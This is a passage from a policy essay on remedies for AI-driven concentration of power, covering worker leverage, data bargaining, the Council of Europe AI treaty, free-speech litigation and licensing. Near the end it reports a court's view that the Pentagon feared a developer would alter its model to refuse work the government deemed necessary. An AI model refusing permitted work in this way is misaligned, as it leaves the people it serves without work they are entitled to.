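The comparison between oil and AI is also imperfect. AI profits currently go to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that relied on taxing a handful of AI companies would have to listen to them, whereas the worry about oil is that a government doesn't have to listen to anyone. But oil replaces only tax revenue, so a dictator with oil still needs people to staff the army and the police. AI might replace them too. Norway's experience is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because Norwegians kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army after they found oil.

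The Gulf states also show why the ability to refuse matters. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. Neither country could function without them, but both governments can deport any who cause trouble. Citizens receive generous benefits and have little political power.

### Is losing leverage a wrong?

In general, nobody is entitled to remain necessary to other people. A bakery does not wrong a miller by switching to a cheaper flour supplier, even if the miller used to get his way by threatening to stop deliveries. If taking away someone's leverage were wrong in itself, introducing any labour-saving machine would have wronged somebody.

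Leverage is also a poor basis for political rights. A surgeon has more of it than a cleaner, and a man too disabled to work may have none, but all three should have the same vote. Some people have far too much leverage already, such as an investor who can threaten to move a factory abroad unless the government cuts his taxes. So citizens have political rights for other reasons, and leverage helps make governments respect those rights.

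On this view, losing economic leverage matters mainly because it endangers other rights. That can justify acting early, because people who have lost the means to resist may be unable to get them back. But the objection weakens if courts, elections and a free press can protect those rights on their own.

Pettit's theory of domination supports a stronger complaint. If a government could ignore its citizens without consequence but respects their rights because its ministers are decent people, the citizens are in the position of a slave with a kindly master. But this complaint applies only if nothing else constrains the government, so losing economic leverage is just part of the wrong.

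The reason citizens lose leverage also matters. A government that replaces its riot police with machines because officers have refused to fire on crowds is deliberately removing a check on its own power, and citizens can object to that before the machines hurt anyone. By contrast, a shop that installs self-service tills wrongs nobody merely by needing fewer cashiers.

### Bargaining over work and data

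Some remedies are meant to preserve people's leverage. Collective bargaining over work does this by letting workers act together. A studio can easily replace one screenwriter who refuses to work with AI, but not thousands at once. A union can use the threat of a strike to win retraining, limits on automation, or a share of the savings. Its power declines as AI gets better at its members' jobs, so a union has good reason to bargain early.

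*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes something similar for information. AI developers need new journalism, research and records of how people use their products. But information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and no single contributor can demand much. Suppose a country has 1,000 local newspapers. An AI company loses little if one refuses to license its articles, but if 800 refuse together, the company's assistant will have little information about recent events in most towns.

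Under their proposal, contributors would hand their rights to a trusted organisation that bargains for all of them. It could negotiate payment, but also limits on what a developer does with the information and a duty to report on it. Three things have to be in place first:

- The law must allow it. Competing newspapers that agree on a price may be forming an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities for a "safe harbour", a clear statement of which joint ventures are lawful.
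- Contributors must be able to stop developers from taking the information anyway, for instance by copying it from the web.
- Both sides need ways to estimate how much a set of data improves a model, or they can't agree on a fair price.

Vincent and colleagues don't think regulation would be enough without such bargaining, because AI companies have political influence and operate across borders. They also doubt that open models would be enough.

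The proposal suits professional journalists better than ordinary users, whose data are harder to withhold and easier to replace. Developers also keep whatever they have already copied, so bargaining power comes from new information. Even so, bargaining as a group is better than the individual property rights over data that Timcke (2025) recommends in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*. If each of ten million people can sell separately, most will accept a few pounds, and the company will not have to negotiate with any of them.

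### Seats, shares and payments

Other remedies give people power or income that does not depend on their being needed. Under Germany's system of codetermination, companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the top managers. Workers therefore get information about plans to automate and a vote on who carries them out. But shareholders usually choose the chair, who can break a tie. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) studied smaller German companies in which workers had a third of the seats, and found little effect on wages, although the companies invested more. At an AI company, a few thousand well-paid engineers might elect the worker directors, even though the company affects a billion people.

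Broad ownership of AI capital would replace lost wages with dividends, and voting shares would also give people some control. But broad ownership is hard to maintain. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, but many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up owning much of the country's industry. A law could stop people from selling their shares, but it would deny cash to those who need it most. Kulveit and colleagues add that owning capital may not preserve power when the economy changes quickly. They give the example of English landowners, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but lost influence to entrepreneurs.

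Timcke thinks democracy depends on redistribution through taxes and public spending, because the rich can otherwise outbid everyone else for the attention of politicians and the media. He also wants governments to tax labour and software equally. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year plus 25% tax, and software that does the same job costs $55,000 plus 5%, the company pays $62,500 for the clerk or $57,750 for the software. It therefore buys the software, even though the clerk is cheaper before tax. Equal tax rates would save the clerk's job at these prices, but not if the software's price fell to $20,000.

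Payments can leave people dependent on whoever makes them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if most citizens live on money from the state, they lose their economic influence over the state and it gains influence over them. In early 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending on its citizens and also banned demonstrations.

The objection is weaker where people can vote. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger payments. A legal right to a fixed sum for everyone would be safer, because officials couldn't threaten to withhold it from their critics. People can also use the money to pay union dues, hire lawyers or support a newspaper. But a payment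 does not by itself give anyone a say in how AI is used, so it works best alongside remedies that give people one.

A public body could buy AI chips and let universities, councils, small companies and campaign groups use them, so that they depend less on a few large companies. Public computing capacity would have to be much larger than it is now. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer completed in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100, while Epoch AI estimates that the world has the equivalent of 16 million H100s. Public computing also would not make a government need its citizens, so ministers should not control the rules on access.

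### Can the state be relied on?

Most of these remedies require laws that powerful companies will oppose. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that neither democracies nor dictatorships can hold such power to account. Companies can move between countries while regulators cannot, and governments that buy surveillance systems have their own reasons for secrecy. He describes investment in AI as a bet that human labour will lose value. He also thinks autonomous AI is moving outside the law altogether, because an algorithm is not a legal person and cannot fear punishment.

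Veitch's last claim goes too far, since the law can still act against whoever builds or uses a system, as it did in the SCHUFA case. His wider pessimism is better founded. A poor record of controlling economic power is a reason not to rely on the state alone, though it doesn't show that laws achieve nothing.

People have sometimes used economic leverage to win legal rights that outlasted it. In 1951 West German miners and steelworkers threatened to strike, and parliament gave them half the seats on their companies' supervisory boards. That law is still in force, although Germany closed its last hard coal mine in 2018. But Germany still needs most of its workers, and nobody knows whether the law would survive if that changed.

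## Which remedies does each ground support?

West German miners wanted seats on their companies' boards, while the Austrian who couldn't get a phone contract wanted an explanation. Neither would have had much use for the other's remedy. People who object to the same AI system may also need different remedies, depending on the ground of their complaint.

### One assistant for a whole region

In a hypothetical region, most employers use one company's assistant to rank job applicants, state schools use it for teaching, and the benefits office uses it to assess claims. With it, employers fill vacancies faster, exam results have improved, and claimants get their money in days instead of weeks.

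The company makes two changes without telling anyone. The assistant stops discussing strikes and trade unions, which the company considers too contentious for a product that children use. It also starts ranking applicants lower if they have gaps in their employment, because the company's data suggest that such people leave new jobs sooner.

Tom, a bookkeeper, falls from fifth to fortieth on an employer's list because the assistant misreads two years of part-time work as a gap. The employer interviews only the top ten. Ruth misses an interview too, but the assistant correctly found a gap in her record, because she spent two years at home looking after her mother.

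| Ground | Who may complain | What they must show | Does users' consent defeat it? | Do good results defeat it? | Main remedies | What these leave untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | People whom the company or its customers have wronged | Breach of a duty owed to them | Only if they understood and had a real alternative | They don't excuse an error, but may justify a general rule | Explanation, review, compensation | The company's power to change the assistant again |
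| Uncontrolled power | Everyone who depends on the assistant | The company can change it at will, and they can't easily avoid it | No, though an easy exit weakens the complaint | No, though they may outweigh it | Limits on changes, rival suppliers, a break-up | Losses people have already suffered |
| Democratic authority | Citizens, including those who never use the assistant | The company took a decision that belonged to the public | No, but a proper public decision would | No, though they may outweigh it | A public decision on the settings | The chance that the majority adopts the same settings |
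| Collective goods | Residents jointly, or an organisation acting for them | Wrongful damage, or a serious risk of it, to a good they share | No | Yes, if the shared good is unharmed | Monitoring, wider standing, reversal of the change | Private losses, and power that does no damage |
| Economic leverage | Workers and citizens who become easier to ignore | The lost leverage was protecting something they are entitled to | No, though a union's agreement might | Partly, if other institutions protect the same things | Bargaining, board seats, shared ownership | People who have nothing to withhold |

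### A review for Tom and a break-up of the company

Tom has the simplest complaint. He can ask for an explanation, correct the mistake and have a person reconsider his application, or seek compensation if the job is no longer available. The employer can't excuse misreading Tom's record even by showing that the assistant chooses better staff than managers used to, just as a hospital can't excuse operating on the wrong knee by pointing to its excellent survival rate.

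The company may add that Tom ticked a box agreeing to automated ranking, but if he had refused, he would have lost his chance at most of the jobs he could do. The reply would be fair if half the region's employers ranked applicants some other way.

When many employers share one ranking, its mistakes also do more damage. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If they judge independently, all five will reject only 1 good applicant in 100,000. If they all rely on the same faulty ranking, they will all reject the same one in ten. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself but becomes one when it shuts somebody out of a wide range of opportunities. Tom therefore needs a correction that reaches every employer, not just a review by one of them.

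A review would not help Ruth, because she really does have a gap. She has to challenge the rule itself. Under EU law she could claim indirect sex discrimination, since more women than men leave work to care for relatives. The employer would then have to show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Evidence that the rule finds people who stay would be part of that defence, so good results matter more here than in Tom's case. If Ruth wins, the employer has to drop the rule, which also helps other carers.

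Even if Tom and Ruth both succeed, the company can invent another rule the following night. The complaint about uncontrolled power rests on that possibility, so people could have made the complaint before anything changed. Tom's neighbour, who got an interview, can make it too, without having to show that the new settings are worse than the old ones.

Suppose a regulator agrees with her and splits the company into three competing suppliers. Each has power over fewer people, and a school can choose a supplier whose assistant will discuss strikes. Future applicants like Tom may also benefit, because three different systems are less likely to make the same mistake about the same person. But Tom still has neither the job nor compensation. He would have to bring his own claim, which could be harder unless the regulator had decided which supplier must pay the old company's debts. Ruth may gain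 nothing, because all three suppliers may adopt the same rule if the data show that people with gaps leave sooner.

A break-up also can't remove power that lies outside the company. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026), the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks in June 2026. If all three of the region's suppliers depended on models from one country, that country's government could shut down the benefits office as easily as it could before the break-up. The region would need a supplier under another government, or a system it could run itself.

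### Who chooses the settings?

Compensating Tom and splitting up the company would not settle who should decide whether employment gaps count against people, or whether pupils can ask about strikes. For state schools and the benefits office, it is fairly clear that elected representatives, or someone they appoint, should decide, because these institutions act in the citizens' name.

The regional council's contract allowed the company to update the teaching tool, but that didn't authorise it to drop a subject, as the company may say it did. Similarly, a council that lets a cleaning firm change its cleaning products doesn't let the firm decide which classrooms stay open. If the contract expressly let the company choose the topics, the citizens' complaint would be mainly against the council.

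The argument is weaker for private employers. A shop may prefer applicants without employment gaps, and it doesn't need voters' permission to do so. But when most employers in a region follow the same ranking, the ranking determines who can work there, much as a licensing law would. This gives the public a reason to decide whether a rule may apply so widely, though not to choose every employer's criteria.

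A million users who clicked "accept" have not made this decision, because each accepted the terms only for herself and nobody asked her what the rule for everyone should be. A council vote would answer the complaint that the company decided without authority, though Ruth might not like the result. If the council held hearings and then kept the rule on gaps, she could still object that the rule discriminates against women.

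The assistant's silence about strikes is a different problem because it hardly harms any one pupil, who can go to the library instead. The loss is greater if most of the region's pupils leave school without knowing what a union does, since they later find it harder to argue with one another about pay or employment law. Residents share that loss, and a teachers' association could complain on their behalf.

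The association would need evidence, perhaps from a similar region whose schools use another assistant. Suppose that before the change, 60% of pupils in each region could explain how workers call a strike. Two years after it, the figure is 45% in the first region and 58% in the other. The share fell by 15 points in the first and 2 in the other, so the best estimate of the assistant's effect is a fall of 13 points. A new syllabus or a local teacher shortage could also explain the difference, and the association would have to rule these out.

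If the figures had not changed, perhaps because teachers covered the subject themselves, the complaint about a collective good would mostly disappear. Better mathematics results would not have the same effect, even if they were worth more to the region than knowledge about strikes, because they are not evidence that public debate is unharmed.

Workers have a further reason to object to both changes. They will find it harder to organise if the assistant won't explain how, and a shared ranking makes it easier to punish those who do. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator discovered that dozens of construction companies had secretly checked job applicants against files on more than 3,000 workers, many of whom had been active in unions. The region's assistant could penalise strikers by accident if a long strike appeared as a gap in their records.

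Losing leverage isn't a wrong in itself, for the reasons given in the previous section. The workers would have to show that their leverage protected something they are entitled to, such as being able to refuse dangerous work without losing their livelihoods. A union could then bargain to have strikes left out of the ranking, and a seat on the company's board would give workers a say in later changes. Neither remedy would do much for a benefits claimant who is too ill to work and so has no labour to withhold.

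### How a treaty ranks the grounds

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has drawn up the first binding international treaty on AI. This Framework Convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 1 treats the three equally, stating that activities involving AI should be "fully consistent" with all of them, but the duties in the later articles are not equally strict.

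Under Article 4, states must take measures "to ensure" that such activities are consistent with their obligations to protect human rights. Under Article 5, their measures need only "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, and "seek to protect" people's fair access to public debate and ability to form opinions freely. The Council of Europe's official commentary (2024) explains that states may choose how to meet their human rights obligations but must achieve the result.

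If a government passes a sensible law against political bias in AI assistants and enforces it properly, it has probably done what Article 5 requires, even if the law doesn't work. But if the benefits office's software discriminates against disabled claimants, having passed a sensible law against discrimination is no defence for the government.

The treaty is strictest where there was already law to build on. States have been signing human rights treaties for decades and have courts that apply them, whereas "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition, according to the commentary. The drafters also did not intend to create any new human rights. The treaty's strictness is therefore a poor guide to whether a fair election matters more than a fair job interview, and it is not enough to conclude that the drafters thought democracy mattered less.

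The difference is greatest for remedies. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies only for "violations of human rights", and only as far as a state's other international obligations already require them. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, people must get enough information to contest its decisions about them and must be able to complain to an authority. This could help Ruth, who may not know that the rule on gaps exists. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

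Article 14 also requires that the information be enough for people to contest the use of the system itself, "where relevant and appropriate". On a generous reading, Ruth could challenge the benefits office or an employer for using the assistant at all, as well as her own place on a list. But each state decides which systems affect human rights significantly enough for these duties to apply.

No article requires a remedy for damage to democracy. The teachers' association would therefore have to base its complaint on human rights, perhaps the pupils' right to receive information. According to the commentary, effective redress may sometimes include complaints by public interest organisations, if national law allows them.

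The treaty does more to prevent damage to democracy than to repair it. States must monitor the risks AI poses to democracy and provide for somebody to be accountable if it does harm. They must also consider, but need not impose, a moratorium or ban on uses they regard as incompatible with democracy. Under Article 19, they must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion "as appropriate". So the region's citizens might get a public discussion of the assistant's settings, but the treaty would not oblige anyone to follow their decision.

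The treaty hardly addresses uncontrolled power or economic leverage. According to the commentary, the treaty "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI, although the commentary asks states to consider imbalances of power when they assess risks. The preamble also encourages states to consider employment, but no article provides for breaking up a dominant company or giving workers a seat on its board. The treaty also excludes national defence, although critics who worry about leverage especially fear armies that no longer need soldiers.

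Pettit's followers could still find some use for Article 26, which requires each state to have independent oversight bodies with adequate powers and resources. A company that has to answer to such a body can't do entirely as it likes. However, these bodies check whether the state is meeting its treaty obligations. If the company violated nobody's rights and didn't damage democracy or the rule of law, they would have little reason to stop it from changing its assistant every night.

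The European Parliament recently made a similar distinction. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, it voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution that does not itself change the law. The resolution proposes giving individuals a right to "algorithmic transparency" by adding it to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also proposes a small "observatory" inside the parliament, at no extra cost, to analyse AI's effects on democratic processes.

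### The choice over private companies

States must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. In the imagined region, this would cover the benefits office, the state schools, and the company's contract work for them. But when a private employer uses the same assistant to rank Tom, the state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks.

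Each state must declare which option it will take, and can amend its declaration at any time. The commentary allows voluntary measures, so a government could try to meet its duty through an industry agreement. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds it hard to tell the two options apart, because even a state that chooses other measures has a binding duty to address the risks. That reading of the treaty is right, but the choice would matter a good deal to Tom, because a law based on the treaty's obligations could give him a way to contest the ranking that an industry agreement might not.

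Early drafts of the treaty would have protected him better. Stoyanova recounts that they covered public bodies and private companies alike, and gave people specific rights, including a right to human review. A draft published in July 2023 dropped both. Campaign groups complained that the involvement of countries such as the United States had weakened the treaty's safeguards. Stoyanova could not establish which governments had asked for what, because the Council of Europe keeps their negotiating positions confidential, as it normally does with treaties. Citizens therefore can't find out whether their government argued against these protections.

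CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that PACE welcomed the final draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. In the declarations so far, Norway has promised to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, though the Act's main rules on recruitment software don't apply yet. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures.

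None of this binds anyone yet, because the treaty is not in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but only the EU had ratified the treaty. It did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes the EU as the treaty's first party.

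The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories have to ratify, including three member states. The treaty would then take effect three to four months later. If the last of the four ratified on 10 January 2027, for example, it would take effect on 1 May. Until then, Tom and Ruth would have to rely on national and EU law.

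## What if the grounds conflict, or the remedy concentrates power itself?

A regulator could order a review of Tom's application and also break up the company, because neither remedy interferes with the other. Other complaints are harder to satisfy together. In 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that turn ordinary photos of real people into nude images. The state Senate passed the ban unanimously, and all but one member of the House supported it. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued because it thinks the law restricts free speech. A judge let the law stand while the case continued, but on 2 October a federal appeals court suspended it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

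The people in the photographs have a right, and nearly every Minnesota legislator agreed with them, but xAI claims a right too. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company says its tool already has safeguards against such images, and that it has begun suing users it accuses of bypassing them.

### Speech and property against regulation

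xAI relies on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, gives two reasons why it should cover what an AI writes. Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, so the government may not stop them from reading a chatbot's answers. Developers also exercise editorial control, much as newspapers do, when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse.

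American courts have mostly avoided deciding whether these arguments work. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had been using. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that in May 2025 the judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that stage to hold that the words were protected speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to a false statement by ChatGPT, much as if OpenAI had published it, and OpenAI won. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan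 her husband's murder told a federal court that the First Amendment could not shield OpenAI.

Denying AI output all protection would be dangerous. EFF, an American digital rights group, warns that the government could then ban chatbots that criticise it. Readers would lose most from such a ban, and their interest in hearing criticism doesn't depend on whether a chatbot has opinions of its own.

The argument from editorial control is less attractive, because a company that directs its assistant's words more closely has a better claim to be speaking through it but also more power over the people who rely on it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a law that restricts personalised social media feeds for children. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he thought such feeds reflect users' interests and are not the platforms' speech. A developer that secretly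 trained its assistant to favour the Greens might therefore have a stronger free-speech claim than the platforms did, because it was steering its users.

Users also have a claim to useful information. In 1988 two people ate mushrooms that an encyclopaedia had described as safe, became so ill that they needed liver transplants, and sued the publisher. They lost because the court feared that such lawsuits would deter people from writing about anything risky. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech group FIRE, makes the same argument about AI. FIRE expects developers who face broad liability to block whole subjects, such as which chemicals will clean a bathroom. That would be hardest on people who can't afford professional advice. But a developer can correct its assistant overnight, which a publisher can't do with a book it has already sold. The developer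 therefore has much less excuse if it knows its assistant recommends poisonous mushrooms and does nothing.

Rules against manipulation can also be too vague. From July 2027, a Californian law will require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent companion chatbots from doing certain things when talking to children, such as claiming to be human or using "excessive praise or flattery". FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* asks how anyone can tell what counts as excessive. That is a fair objection to the rule on flattery, but a weak one to the rule on claiming to be human, which a company can easily understand and follow.

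Developers also appeal to property rights. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish a summary of the data they use to train generative AI. xAI argues that the details are trade secrets protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that the law forces it to speak (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March a judge refused to suspend the law and criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI has appealed.

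The strength of such a claim depends partly on what the government has led owners to expect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a pesticide maker's trade secrets were property. But it let the government disclose safety data that the company had submitted, under rules allowing disclosure, to get permission to sell its products. If the government had promised secrecy and then published the data, it might have owed compensation.

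Disclosure rules have so far done better in court than bans. In August 2026 a judge in Manhattan dismissed X's challenge to a New York law that makes large social networks report how they handle hate speech. Stempel (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech law*, quotes the judge's comparison with Burger King, which decides what food to sell but can still report the calories as a fact. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* goes further, defending California's training-data law as good for free speech because it helps people make informed decisions about AI.

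### When a majority votes for surveillance

In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland because an insurer's detectives had secretly followed a woman who was claiming accident benefits. Swiss law didn't say clearly enough when insurers could do this. Parliament passed a law that did, and in 2018 nearly 65% of voters approved it in a referendum.

The vote answered part of the woman's complaint, since detectives now had rules to follow and the public had authorised them. But it didn't settle whether following someone is a fair response to a doubtful claim, and most voters had little reason to expect a detective outside their own homes. AI could make this imbalance worse by letting a benefits office search every claimant's posts and payments for less than it now costs to follow a few of them. An essay in Compact, an American political magazine, predicts that AI will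 make anonymity impossible by tracking speakers across platforms. That may be an overstatement, but anonymity will probably become harder and more expensive to maintain.

Here democratic authority conflicts with individual rights. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps", meaning that a majority's wishes aren't normally enough to override them. Jeremy Waldron objects, in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), that people disagree about which rights they have, and that judges also settle this disagreement by majority vote, but with far fewer voters. His argument assumes a society in which most people take minorities' rights seriously, so it is least convincing when the majority can impose surveillance only on people it already distrusts, such as benefits claimants or immigrants.

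### The people who lose by waiting

Regulation can delay things that people badly need. In 1962 the United States began requiring drug makers to prove that new medicines worked. *The Digital Gorilla* describes how critics blamed stricter reviews for a "drug lag" that kept beneficial treatments from patients in the name of safety.

Suppose an AI system for reading scans would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, and a regulator takes six months to check it. If the system is sound, the delay leads to 1,000 deaths. If the system has a hidden flaw, it would cause 50,000 deaths before doctors stopped using it, and the check would prevent them. Checking saves lives on average if more than about 1 system in 50 has such a flaw.

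A patient who dies during the six months has a complaint even if the policy is right, but it doesn't follow that he was entitled to the system. In 2007 an American appeals court ruled by 8 to 2 that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs that are still in trials. But in 1992, after protests by AIDS activists, the US drug regulator had already created a faster route to approval for treatments of serious diseases, based on early evidence. Regulators can often reduce the harm from delay in this way for the people who suffer most from it. Lost income is easier to deal with than death, because a government can compensate a builder who has to wait a year for better software.

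The complaint also counts more against some rules than others. The essay in Compact calls it "moral blackmail" to suggest that anyone who objects to AI wants to give up modern medicine. That's a fair reply for supporters of narrow rules, since a check on software that argues with voters needn't delay software that reads scans. Supporters of a halt to all advanced models can't give the same reply to someone like the woman with an incurable disease described earlier.

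### Testing a licence for political persuasion

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places use a proportionality test to decide when a government may restrict a right. The government has to pass four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the restriction serves a purpose that can justify limiting the right.
2. Suitability: it helps to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity: no milder measure would achieve the purpose as well.
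4. Balance: the benefit is worth the loss to people whose right the government restricts.

A law could ban anyone from using AI to persuade voters without a licence from an electoral commission. The commission would test each system for accuracy and hidden slant, and could refuse a licence.

The government can legitimately aim to keep elections fair, but not to protect voters from good arguments, so it can't justify the law merely by showing that AI is persuasive.

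The licence would probably help somewhat. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people often failed to notice when an AI's claims were inaccurate, and the commission could refuse systems that make too many inaccurate ones. The licence can be a suitable measure without stopping everyone, even though foreign groups could still use open-weight models without one. The campaigns could hold their conversations in the week before the vote, so it helps their case little that most of the persuasion faded within months.

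The licence is more likely to fail the test of necessity, because other measures might achieve nearly as much without making anyone ask permission to campaign. The law could require a label saying that a machine is making the argument and who paid for it. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but a label would still show voters whose interests the argument may serve, and it was never meant to weaken honest arguments. The law could also deal with false claims by making campaigns publish what their systems tell voters, so that journalists and opponents can check it, and by punishing deliberate lies. These measures would work less well against a hidden slant in an assistant that millions of people consult in private, which is a good reason to require independent tests of the largest assistants.

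The licence also does badly when its harms are weighed against its benefits. An official can silence a campaign by refusing it a licence or by delaying the licence until after polling day, and that official may owe her job to one of the parties.

The legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to make this last step more precise. If the two sides' principles are equally important in general, his formula reduces to:

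(seriousness of the interference × reliability of the evidence for it) ÷ (importance of achieving the aim × reliability of the evidence that the measure would achieve it)

Seriousness and importance can each score 1, 2 or 4, and reliability can score 1, ½ or ¼. Seriousness and importance are each multiplied by their reliability, then the first result is divided by the second. The right prevails if the answer is above 1. The licence certainly (1) interferes seriously (4) with political speech. Fair elections matter a great deal (4), but it is only plausible (½) that the licence would protect them. The answer is (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 2, so the licence fails. A duty to publish campaign messages is a light interference (1), which gives (1 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = ½, so it passes. However, someone who considered the licence a moderate interference (2) would get exactly 1, a tie. People who use the formula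 have to state their judgements, but they can't use it to show whose judgements are correct.

American courts use different tests, but they would probably reject the licence too. Montana has a law against deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election. A former state legislator and his political committee sued after people complained about mailers that showed candidates holding pride flags. According to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026), a federal judge held that the law probably violated the plaintiffs' right to free speech, and blocked enforcement only against them. The imagined licence would restrict far more speech than Montana's law.

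### Rights as absolute limits

Some philosophers think rights should not be weighed at all. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated them as side constraints, which nobody may violate even to achieve a very good result. If free speech is a right of this kind and an AI's campaign messages count as speech, the licence is wrong however much it would help. Much then depends on what counts as speech, and judges have good reason to be cautious about including AI output. By contrast, a judge who applies the proportionality test can accept that the messages are speech and still uphold a sensible restriction.

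Absolute limits are most useful when someone makes a frightening forecast. If a government says that AI might kill everyone, almost any surveillance can seem justified, and citizens may be unable to check the forecast. But not every right can be absolute. In Minnesota, an absolute right to make images would conflict with an absolute right not to be depicted nude by strangers. A reasonable compromise is to keep a few narrow limits that no benefit can override, such as the bans on torture and on punishing people for their thoughts, and use the proportionality test for other rights. This compromise could allow the duty to publish campaign messages, but not a duty to reveal one's political beliefs to a machine.

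### Who could misuse the remedies?

Most remedies for private power give the state more to do. Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, warns that many recent autocrats came to power through elections and claimed to protect people while disabling the media, universities and other branches of government. A power that a decent government uses to restrain AI companies may therefore pass to a government that wants to use those companies against its critics.

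Public ownership is one such remedy. Compact mentions that plans to partly nationalise AI companies have support from both the right-wing populist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The US government bought about 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, though it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. A small stake like this gives the public some money but little control. A tenth of a company worth $1 trillion would be worth about $300 to each American.

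A controlling stake in an AI company would give ministers power over it, including over what its assistant tells voters about the opposition. They would also profit from a company they were supposed to regulate, and the profits might make them less dependent on their citizens, as in the oil states. An independent fund could hold the shares instead. Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund and may invest it only abroad, so ministers can't use it to reward or punish Norwegian companies. But a fund that never votes its shares does nothing to limit an AI company's power over its users.

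Licensing leaves companies in private hands but gives officials a way to punish them. A recent dispute, though not about a licence, shows how a government might use such power. In March 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, after the company insisted on contractual limits on how the government could use its models. The label allows the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September a court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but one win was enough for the government to put the company's business with contractors at risk.

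The majority in Washington did not doubt Anthropic's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. This fear resembles the tenants' complaint about their provider, but the tenants, unlike the Pentagon, can't punish the provider.

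Under a licensing law, officials would have similar power over every developer. Large companies might also support expensive requirements that keep out smaller rivals. Courts can prevent some abuses if the law sets clear standards and deadlines for officials and requires them to explain refusals. But judges often defer to a government that cites national security, and a developer may lose its customers before it wins its case.

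A single international authority could restrain companies and governments that no country can restrain alone. In 1946 the United States proposed one for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and no country could have vetoed punishments for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority.

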